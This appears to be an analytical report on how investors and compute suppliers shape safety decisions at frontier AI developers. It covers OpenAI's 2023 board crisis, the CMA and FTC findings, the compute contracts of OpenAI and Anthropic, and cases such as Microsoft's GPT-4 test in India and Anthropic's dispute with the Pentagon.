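At the start of November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors. Three were executives: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. A majority of the six could dismiss the chief executive.

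Microsoft had no seat or vote on the board. Its 2019 and 2021 agreements gave it the right to appoint a director of the nonprofit, but it never used that right, and the 2023 agreements dropped it, according to the CMA. A Microsoft director would not have prevented Altman's removal, because the four directors who voted for it would still have been a majority on a board of seven.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he said he had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The independent directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo based largely on screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He withheld it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

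Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that Sutskever and the three independent directors voted 4–0 on Friday 17 November to dismiss Altman. They also removed him and Brockman from the board and made Murati interim chief executive. According to court filings reviewed by the technology news site GeekWire, Murati warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. By that night Brockman and several researchers had resigned.

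Altman was on a call with the board when Nadella texted him at 7:42 on Saturday morning. Investors were already campaigning for his return, according to Fortune (2023). That evening Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had papers ready for a new subsidiary that could support Altman.

That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. The talks ended quickly because of what Sutskever called practical obstacles. He testified that the other directors were much more supportive than he was, and that Toner was the most supportive. Toner disputes this and says she did not arrange the call with Anthropic (Marketing AI Institute).

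By Sunday the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Late that night Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI lab. By Monday afternoon nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back.

On Tuesday 21 November, Scott said publicly that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join the lab. Late that evening, OpenAI announced a settlement. Altman would return as chief executive, Toner and McCauley would resign, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would join D'Angelo on the board. Sutskever also left the board. The changes took effect on 29 November, when OpenAI said Microsoft would get a non-voting observer (Fortune (2023)).

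The old board won some concessions. D'Angelo stayed, Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and the new board would investigate what had happened. Altman told Microsoft's executives the terms were "bullshit" but said he would accept them to save the company.

### The pressures on the board

After the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that it would be consistent, and he disagreed. Sutskever, whose memo had helped start the process of removing Altman, testified at the 2026 trial that he had voted to reinstate him because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called it "a Hail Mary". That he changed sides largely for this reason is the best evidence that the employees' threat was decisive.

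It is less clear how spontaneous the revolt was. McCauley testified that the board had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Altman told the jury that he had accepted the board's decision, and that the next morning the directors asked him to come back (Daily Journal). His Saturday texts confirm that he was talking to the board by then, but he could also have been rallying the staff.

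Employees also had money at stake. A pending sale of their shares would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion, almost three times the $29 billion valuation in a deal that April. *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) reported that the sale would probably collapse without Altman. The sale therefore gave staff a strong reason to want him back, even if the buyers threatened nobody.

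Microsoft's offer made leaving OpenAI less risky for employees. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing the team would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI. That money would have matched employees' pay and replaced their unvested equity. Microsoft also had the computers and a licence to most of OpenAI's technology, so the team could probably have continued much of its work there.

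But Microsoft did not start the revolt. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. Nadella testified that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but better than letting it go to a competitor. On the night of the settlement, Microsoft (2023) published a statement in which Altman said he was looking forward to returning "w satya's support".

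The venture capital funds were in a much weaker position. Khosla Ventures, Sequoia, Thrive Capital and others held claims on OpenAI's profits but, in Mathews's words, had "no actual control". Tong, Hu and Godoy reported on the Monday, in *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO’s abrupt firing*, that some investors were taking legal advice about suing the board. It was unclear what they would have alleged, and OpenAI's investors had agreed that its mission came before their returns. Altman returned before any suit became public.

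The funds' interests also differed from Microsoft's. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the funds' stakes in OpenAI might have become worthless, while Microsoft would have had the team. Microsoft's offer gave the funds another reason to press for Altman's return.

There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing that week, but it may not have needed to. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing, and the directors knew that they would depend on it to rebuild OpenAI and that it was offering to hire everyone who left.

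### What the CMA found

The British competition authority opened its investigation on 8 December 2023 because it suspected that these events had given Microsoft more control over OpenAI. After reading internal documents from both companies, it concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver". The dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft, which was told less than an hour before the public announcement. Microsoft then dealt mainly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI and had very little direct contact with the directors.

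The CMA also found that Altman "may not have been reinstated" without Microsoft's active support, and that Altman, the other executives and the staff played important parts in the outcome too. These findings contradict both the claim that Microsoft engineered Altman's return and the claim that it only watched.

The CMA said that Microsoft's role in choosing the new directors was "not decisive", but it blacked out the next sentence. Court exhibits from the 2026 trial show that Altman discussed candidates by text with Nadella, Scott and Smith on 21 November. In an unredacted version of the thread, reported by GeekWire, Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google Cloud. Neither Greene nor Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, joined the board. Nadella testified that he objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

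Summers joined the board despite Microsoft's objection. Smith had called him "too risky", but Altman said he could accept him. Nadella had suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board four months later.

Nadella said at the trial that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions (GeekWire). Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for Elon Musk, told reporters that Nadella had confirmed he was the one to "personally vet and approve" the new directors (California Insider). The choice of Summers supports the CMA's view over Toberoff's. But the thread suggests that Microsoft had something close to an informal veto over people linked to its rivals, because Altman needed its support and passed its views on to the board.

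### Was the dismissal a safety decision?

The board said in its announcement (OpenAI, 2023) that Altman "was not consistently candid" with the directors and that this made it harder for them to do their job. The announcement did not mention a dangerous model, a failed test or a launch.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's firing for the new board, reviewing more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to a summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm found that the old directors fired Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. It also found that they had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale had better access to the evidence than any journalist, but its client was a board that owed its position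 to the settlement, and OpenAI published only the summary.

The former directors put more weight on safety, though to differing degrees. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight of the business were growing at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). A year before Altman's firing, she and Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

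Toner's testimony was mostly about honesty. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported that she attributed the dismissal to a "pattern of behavior" rather than a single act. In 2024 she had said Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper more favourable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's (Fortune (2024)). Altman told the jury he doubted a lack of candour was the full reason for his dismissal. When asked why none of the directors he suggested had a safety background, Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem.

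The accusation closest to a safety decision concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI had announced earlier that month. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Sutskever's memo covered the episode, but he admitted in his deposition that he had relied on Murati's account. He did not know whether the model had gone through OpenAI's deployment safety board, or whether Altman had opposed a review. Murati complained more broadly in her testimony that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)).

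These accounts conflict less than they appear to. A chief executive's lack of candour can be a safety problem even if no particular model is in dispute, because directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them cannot be sure that a model has passed its tests. But none of the accounts describes the board trying to delay or withdraw a model in November 2023, so the staff and investors did not reverse a safety decision in the ordinary sense. They did restore a chief executive with great influence over later releases, and removed directors who had wanted closer oversight of him.

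All the main witnesses had something to gain or defend. Altman and Microsoft were defendants, Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats, and Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. The court dismissed Musk's suit without deciding whose account was right.

### How the reversal happened

The board was replaced, but no investor had the right to remove the directors, and nobody used a veto or gave the board an order. Altman testified that the old board, which had fired him, also rehired him and appointed the new board. It took those later steps under economic pressure, mainly because OpenAI was about to lose almost all its staff. In an interview that lawyers raised at the trial, Altman said the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure (California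 Insider).

If the employees had been willing to stay, Microsoft would have gained Altman, Brockman and perhaps a few researchers, while OpenAI carried on under Shear. If Microsoft had offered nothing, the employees could still have resigned, but they would have needed another employer, or new funding and computing power. The employees' threat to resign was therefore necessary to overturn the board's decision, and Microsoft's support may also have been necessary.

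The same combination could defeat a real safety decision. Suppose a board withholds a model, most of the staff disagree with the decision, and a large investor offers to hire them. Like OpenAI's directors, the board would have the legal right to stand by its decision, but it might be left with a company that could not operate. An investor would find it much harder to apply this pressure if the staff supported the delay.

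### A larger board and Microsoft's observer

The table shows how the nonprofit's board changed.

| Date | Directors | Microsoft's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | No seat |
| After the dismissal | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | No seat |
| 29 November 2023 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo | Non-voting observer announced |
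| March 2024 | The same three, plus Altman, Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo | Observer |
| January 2025 | The same seven, plus Paul Nakasone, Zico Kolter and Adebayo Ogunlesi | No observer |

The only formal role Microsoft gained at the nonprofit from the crisis was the right to a board observer, which it held from December 2023 to July 2024. It gave up the right while competition authorities were examining its ties to OpenAI. Apple had been expected to get a similar role but did not take one. Meyer (2024) welcomed the outcome in *It’s for the best that Microsoft and Apple won’t be observing OpenAI’s board meetings*.

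In 2023, a board observer might not have given Microsoft earlier warning of Altman's dismissal, since Sutskever and the independent directors planned it without telling Altman or Brockman, who were full board members.

On a board of ten, a majority is six, so four directors could no longer dismiss the chief executive. Altman was also the only executive on the board, and the CMA thought the larger, mostly independent board might provide more oversight. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she had worried the directors appointed after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Kolter, who researches AI safety, did not join the board until August 2024.

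## Can a compute supplier control a developer it does not own?

A compute supplier can put heavy pressure on a developer it does not own, but no competition authority has publicly found that such pressure amounted to control of a frontier developer. Britain's CMA came closest when it found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI, which came from its funding and its rights to OpenAI's technology as well as from the computing it supplied. Supply contracts have since grown to hundreds of billions of dollars, and their fixed payments give developers a reason to avoid long delays even if no supplier objects to them.

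### How a supplier applies pressure

A developer needs thousands of specialised chips linked together to train a model, and then needs chips to answer users' requests for as long as the model is on sale. Few companies can provide enough of them. In January 2025 the CMA provisionally found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all had strong positions in this market.

A compute supplier can stop a developer's launch more easily than it can force one. It can deliver capacity late, ration it among customers, raise the price of the next contract or attach a condition to it. Suppose Calder AI needs 50,000 more chips to launch a new model. Its supplier can prevent the launch by giving those chips to someone else. But if Calder's managers have decided to withhold the model, they don't need the chips yet. To make them launch it, the supplier would have to threaten something they do need, such as the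 capacity for Calder's next training run.

Limits caused by a shortage of chips can also be mistaken for caution. In April 2026, while Anthropic was restricting access to its Claude Mythos model over the risk of misuse, Richard Whaling of the security start-up Charlemagne Labs told Fortune (2026) that he shared the concern but thought Anthropic probably lacked the computing capacity to serve the model at scale. If he was right, the restriction is weaker evidence that Anthropic is willing to give up revenue for safety than it first appears.

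The table lists the contract terms that do most to determine a supplier's leverage.

| Term | What it means | Effect on a decision to withhold a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusivity | The developer must buy some or all of its computing from one supplier | The developer cannot easily escape a threat to ration capacity |
| Right of first refusal | The supplier can take a new order before a competitor does | The developer can go elsewhere only for what the supplier declines |
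| Minimum purchase | The developer pays a set amount even if it uses less | A delay saves little on computing |
| Licence | The supplier may use or sell the developer's models | The supplier may be able to launch a model itself |
| Consent right | The developer needs the supplier's approval for certain deals | The supplier can block a deal, but cannot order a release |
| Chip co-design | The two companies design chips and software to work together | Moving to another supplier takes longer |
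| Loans or shares | The supplier also finances the developer | Funding may depend on sales or on deliveries of chips |

### What the CMA found at OpenAI

From December 2023 to 5 March 2025, the CMA investigated whether Microsoft had moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control. It demanded information from both companies and read internal documents going back to the negotiations before their 2023 agreements. These documents matter because what the companies themselves said changed.

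Microsoft conceded that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy materially since 2019. OpenAI at first denied even that, and said it alone decided which models to build and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. In September 2024 it told the CMA that Microsoft had levers over five critical inputs and gave examples of their use. The documents supported much of what OpenAI said, though it may have had something to gain from making Microsoft look powerful, since by the following month the companies were describing new supply terms to the CMA.

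**Finance.** Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and its formal rights were mostly ordinary investor protections. The CMA still found instances of Microsoft using its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's funding was falling by late 2024, when it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Microsoft, and obtained a $4.4 billion credit line from banks.

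Microsoft had been OpenAI's only supplier of computing for years. Their 2023 contract, due to last about eight years, required Microsoft to build a series of supercomputers and OpenAI to buy them, but OpenAI's needs grew so fast that they had to sign further agreements. The CMA concluded that OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for computing gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure". Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds.

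**Intellectual property.** Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with exceptions including artificial general intelligence, and the contracts contained consent provisions. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product alone, using the interface that OpenAI sells to any developer. Microsoft seems to have been content with OpenAI making a deal with Apple.

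Microsoft could obstruct some of OpenAI's plans, but de facto control would have required the power to determine them. OpenAI found other investors, arranged other computing capacity and launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a product aimed at Microsoft's business customers. The CMA therefore found a high degree of material influence without de facto control. Too much time had passed for the CMA to review the 2019 investment, so the finding of material influence had no legal consequence.

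The CMA's decision might have been different a few months earlier. On 21 January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced that it had exchanged its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new capacity for a right of first refusal. OpenAI could also build capacity with others, mainly for research and training. This allowed it to pursue Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX that planned to invest $100 billion initially. Microsoft remained the only supplier for the interface through which other businesses use OpenAI's models. The CMA wrote that it had reached its conclusion "particularly in light of" OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft, and did not say what it would have concluded under the old terms. The case therefore leaves open whether a fully exclusive supplier that is also the main funder and licensee controls the developer.

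Outsiders can check very little of the reasoning. The CMA blacked out the five critical inputs, the options in a Microsoft strategy paper of August 2023, the subject of the consent provisions and most of the examples of pressure. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any of the blacked-out examples concerned the timing of a model's release.

### The American study

In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to answer questions about their agreements and strategy. The orders were for a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic, and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. The commission's staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

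The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained significant equity and, in some cases, a share of the developers' revenue. They also had consultation, control and exclusivity rights of varying strength. The developers had to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud services. If a cloud company invests $4 billion on condition that the developer spends $3 billion of it on the investor's servers, the developer has only $1 billion to spend elsewhere, and its software soon runs on that investor's chips.

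The cloud companies also received technical and business information that their competitors could not get. In a dispute over safety, that information might matter more than the equity. A supplier that knows how training is going could learn about a troublesome model before the developer's own shareholders do and start arguing for its release.

The FTC had the contracts, but its published study described many of their terms only generally, to protect confidential information. The study warned that the partnerships might make it harder to switch suppliers and deprive other developers of chips and engineers, but it did not find any of them illegal. Two of the five commissioners dissented from part of the study. It was about competition, so it did not consider whether a cloud company could get a safety decision reversed.

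### OpenAI's contracts since then

Microsoft's control over OpenAI's computing has weakened further. In the October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure cloud services. In April 2026 the two companies announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud, though they would normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

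The licence to OpenAI's technology may now matter more to safety than the servers Microsoft supplies. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights also extended to OpenAI's research, including models meant only for internal use, until 2030 at the latest. It is unclear from the public summaries whether Microsoft could offer its customers a model that OpenAI had decided to withhold. If it could, Microsoft might still sell a model after OpenAI's safety committee had halted OpenAI's own release.

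OpenAI's listing documents are confidential, so the table relies on company announcements, Cerebras's 2026 prospectus and, for Oracle, press reports. These sources rarely show how much OpenAI would owe if it used less compute than planned.

| Supplier | Announced or reported commitment | Other tie to OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | $250 billion of additional cloud services (October 2025) | Shareholder and licensee |
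| Oracle | About $300 billion over roughly five years (September 2025) | Partner in Stargate |
| Amazon | $38 billion over seven years (November 2025), increased by $100 billion over eight years (February 2026) | Shareholder |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion (three contracts in 2025) | OpenAI received CoreWeave shares |
| Cerebras | More than $10 billion (January 2026) | OpenAI received warrants for Cerebras shares and lent Cerebras about $1 billion |

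OpenAI also designs chips with Broadcom and agreed in October 2025 to deploy AMD chips drawing up to six gigawatts of power. AMD gave OpenAI warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares, which OpenAI earns as it deploys the chips and meets other targets. OpenAI would therefore lose or postpone some of the warrants if it stopped expanding, even if no supplier threatened it.

### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic's contracts are easier to study because the company had to describe them before it went public. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require minimum spending "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic can end them only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, though it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

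*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amounts as amended on 2 November. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) adds the leases of chips from Broadcom. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) identifies a commitment to the cloud company Akamai that appears in Akamai's filings but not in Anthropic's prospectus.

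| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Other tie to Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Shareholder, source of further finance, competitor |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Shareholder, source of further finance, competitor |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Shareholder, competitor |
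| Broadcom | $161.2 billion of equipment leases | Five years, according to Reuters | Shareholder, source of further finance |
| SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Competitor |
| Akamai | About $11.6 billion | Not stated | None stated |

Anthropic's commitments for computing and infrastructure totaled $895.4 billion in early November. This excludes an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for more of Google's TPU chips, which Google and other providers are due to supply between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitments and "can walk at any time", according to the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

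### Suppliers who are also owners and lenders

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's shares and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner. Google, Broadcom, Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft bought non-voting shares alongside the public offering. The suppliers' loan and supply agreements give them rights that those shares do not.

Google's remaining offer of finance depends partly on Anthropic meeting targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. Zinner reports that Anthropic has always exceeded the targets, but Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses one. A long delay to an important model could therefore cost Anthropic funding as well as sales. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, notes that the targets are blacked out in the published contract, so outsiders cannot work out how long a delay would make Anthropic miss one.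 Amazon's offer of up to $15 billion depends instead on the delivery of computing capacity, which Anthropic can accept while it holds a model back.

Broadcom has the most unusual combination of roles, because it leases equipment to Anthropic and has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay the rent. Anthropic never receives this money in cash. The notes for these loans carry 9% interest, or 13% if they are issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt. On $10 billion of notes, the first year's interest would be about $930 million at the lower rate and $1.36 billion at the higher one.

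A default could make a large part of the lease payments due at once while reducing Anthropic's ability to borrow from Broadcom to pay them, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Withholding a model would not in itself be a default, but a board considering a very long delay would have to ask whether the company could keep making the lease payments. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Broadcom's roles create "potential conflicts of interest".

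Compute suppliers don't always want faster launches. Google is owed a minimum payment, averaging about $16.5 billion a year, whether or not Anthropic releases a model. It also sells Gemini, which competes with Claude, so it might gain customers from a delay. But as a shareholder, it would prefer Anthropic to grow. Google's contractual rights don't show that it has used them to press Anthropic to speed up or delay a launch.

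### What a three-month delay costs

Suppose Calder AI has sales of $1 billion a month and expects a new model to add $400 million. Each month it pays $850 million for computing, including $250 million for capacity reserved to serve the new model, and $300 million for staff and other costs. The model then fails a safety test, and Calder holds it back for three months.

If Calder had launched on time, it would have made 3 × ($1,400 million − $850 million − $300 million) = $750 million over the quarter. With the delay, it loses 3 × ($1,000 million − $850 million − $300 million), or $450 million. The $1.2 billion difference is all lost sales, because the computing bill stays the same.

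If Calder could cancel the reserved capacity until it was ready to launch, it would save $750 million.

| Contract for the reserved capacity | Launch on time | Three-month delay | Cost of delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed payment | $750 million profit | $450 million loss | $1.2 billion |
| Cancellable without charge | $750 million profit | $300 million profit | $450 million |

The fixed contract makes the same safety decision almost three times as expensive. Calder could recover some of the cost by using the idle chips for research or for its existing models. If that were worth $100 million a month, the delay would cost $900 million. But some customers might leave for a competitor with a better model, and not all of them would return.

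How much this matters depends mainly on Calder's cash reserves. With $5 billion, Calder could cover losses of $150 million a month for almost three years. With $300 million, it would run out after two months and need new money before the delay ended.

A revenue condition could make Calder's position worse. Suppose a supplier has promised Calder $2 billion once Calder's sales over twelve months reach $13 billion. Nine months at the old level and three with the new model would bring in $13.2 billion, enough to qualify. If Calder delays the model through those three months, sales are $12 billion and it has to wait for the money. The supplier has then put economic pressure on Calder without making a threat, through a contract it may have signed long before anyone tested the model.

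Anthropic is in a stronger position than that. According to Sean, it spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Zinner puts the commitments due in the twelve months after September at $70.7 billion. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in September, plus the money it raised in November, would cover that about three and a half times, so it could afford to withhold one model for three months. Its position is harder to judge in the later years, when the remaining $800 billion or more of commitments falls due.

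### Does it help to have several suppliers?

A supplier has much less power to threaten a developer that also uses other suppliers. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst argues that Anthropic has more room for error than smaller developers because it has spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. Anthropic runs its models on four kinds of chips and, according to its prospectus, manages them as "a single, fungible pool". If one supplier cut Anthropic's capacity, Anthropic could move its most important work to the others, provided they had chips to spare.

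Counting suppliers overstates their independence, though. The chips Anthropic leases from Broadcom are TPUs, which Broadcom develops with Google. Those leases and the Google contract total about $282 billion, nearly a third of Anthropic's commitments, excluding the additional TPUs planned from 2028. A TPU shortage or a dispute with Google over the technology could affect both contracts.

SpaceXAI could probably do Anthropic the most damage at short notice. Once it has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, Anthropic's bill will be about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. That is close to the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. From early 2027 either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI would lose a huge customer but also take capacity away from a direct competitor.

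The same clause would also help Anthropic slow down. It could give notice and stop paying for SpaceXAI's capacity three months later, whereas it must pay Google and Amazon for years. A contract that either side can cancel makes a long pause cheaper, but it also makes it easier for the supplier to cut off the developer's compute. A fixed contract does the opposite. A developer gets both protections only if it can cancel and the supplier cannot.

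Owning the data centres would remove some of this dependence. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own. Anthropic would still need chips, and Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Broadcom, which make or design some of the best, already supply it.

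## Have investors overridden safety decisions in other cases?

Leaving aside November 2023, there is no public evidence that an investor has forced a frontier developer to reverse a safety decision. Microsoft came closest in late 2022, when it tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India against OpenAI's advice. It did not have to persuade OpenAI, because it already had the model and a licence to use it.

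| Safety decision | Who objected, and with what rights | Outcome | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI advised against testing GPT-4 in India (2022) | Microsoft, an investor with a licence to the model | Microsoft ran the test | Microsoft confirmed the test; journalists reported OpenAI's advice |
| Anthropic refused to drop limits on military use (2026) | The Pentagon, as a customer with legal powers; some investors wanted a settlement | Anthropic kept the limits and sued | Court filings on the government; mostly unnamed sources on the investors |
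| OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | No investor in public | The cancellation stood | OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model (November 2026) | No shareholder in public | The delay stood, and the shares rose | Public announcement and share prices, but only a few days of them |
| OpenAI and Anthropic had stricter safety frameworks (until 2025 and 2026) | No investor in public | Both companies loosened some of their rules | Published texts; the companies' own reasons |

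### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to review AI systems before release. In late 2022, Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into Bing for some users in India without the board's clearance. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. They reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that the users did not know they were part of it.

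In February 2023, soon after Bing's chatbot launched worldwide, Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* described signs of a public test in India the previous November, including complaints about the chatbot's behaviour. Al-Sibai, in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, credited the discovery to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Microsoft of bypassing a safety board, which neither article had established. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used OpenAI's models, then acknowledged that some had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Companies rarely make such admissions unless they are true, so the missing approval is well established. The claim that OpenAI advised against the test depends on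 the journalists' sources.

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023 even though OpenAI had warned it to go slowly, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Lokmat Times. Microsoft had a licence and a working copy of OpenAI's model, and a few of its teams had access to the code and weights, according to the same report. It used none of the three routes to an override: it gave no order, replaced nobody and, as far as outsiders know, made no threat. Microsoft soon had to limit conversations to five turns because the chatbot behaved erratically in longer ones.

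It is debatable whether this counts as investor power, because an ordinary customer with the same licence could have done the same thing. But Microsoft got the licence as part of its investment, and few ordinary customers receive a developer's weights. A developer that wants its safety decisions to bind a partner like this can either keep the model on servers it controls or write the safety approval into the licence, with a penalty for ignoring it. There is no public sign that OpenAI penalised Microsoft over the test.

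### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that in early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove those limits and sign a new contract allowing "all lawful use". Anthropic refused. The Trump administration then cancelled the company's government deals and designated it a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used only for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

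This dispute was about how a customer could use a model already on sale, whereas most safety commitments concern whether to release one. It is still a useful test, because Anthropic was refusing to allow uses it considered too dangerous, and a powerful outsider wanted it to allow them.

Some investors wanted the company to settle. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) described them racing to contain the damage. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy met his Anthropic counterpart, Dario Amodei, and that the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted other investors to look for a solution. But the investors disagreed about how serious the problem was. The contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, and one fund manager dismissed it as "really just one contract". Others feared that companies supplying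 the Pentagon would have to stop using Claude altogether.

Amazon had particular reason to be careful, since it owns part of Anthropic and also sells cloud services to the government. Semafor's *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* reported that Amazon CEO Andy Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Several other investors kept quiet, and one said that speaking up might make things worse. Investors were more willing to object through trade groups. One group, whose members include Amazon and Nvidia, wrote to oppose such a supply-chain risk designation, though its letter did not name Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) adds that groups representing Google and Apple also asked the President to reconsider.

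Amodei tried to calm customers and investors by arguing that the statute behind the designation could not affect business unrelated to specific Pentagon contracts (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*). On 9 March Anthropic sued in a federal court in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington. It argued that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its views, and had exceeded its authority under the supply-chain law (OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026)).

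The first two rulings, both preliminary, were split. Later in March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April the appeals court refused to suspend a related designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the case.

The government could do far more damage to Anthropic than any of its investors could. Lightspeed could have declined to invest more, but the Pentagon could tell other companies to stop using Anthropic's product. Anthropic also had better legal defences against the government. Because the First Amendment restricts public officials, Anthropic could ask a judge to strike down the designation, but it could not have sued a fund for refusing to invest over the same policy. A statutory designation also leaves documents for a court to examine, while an investor's phone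 call may leave none.

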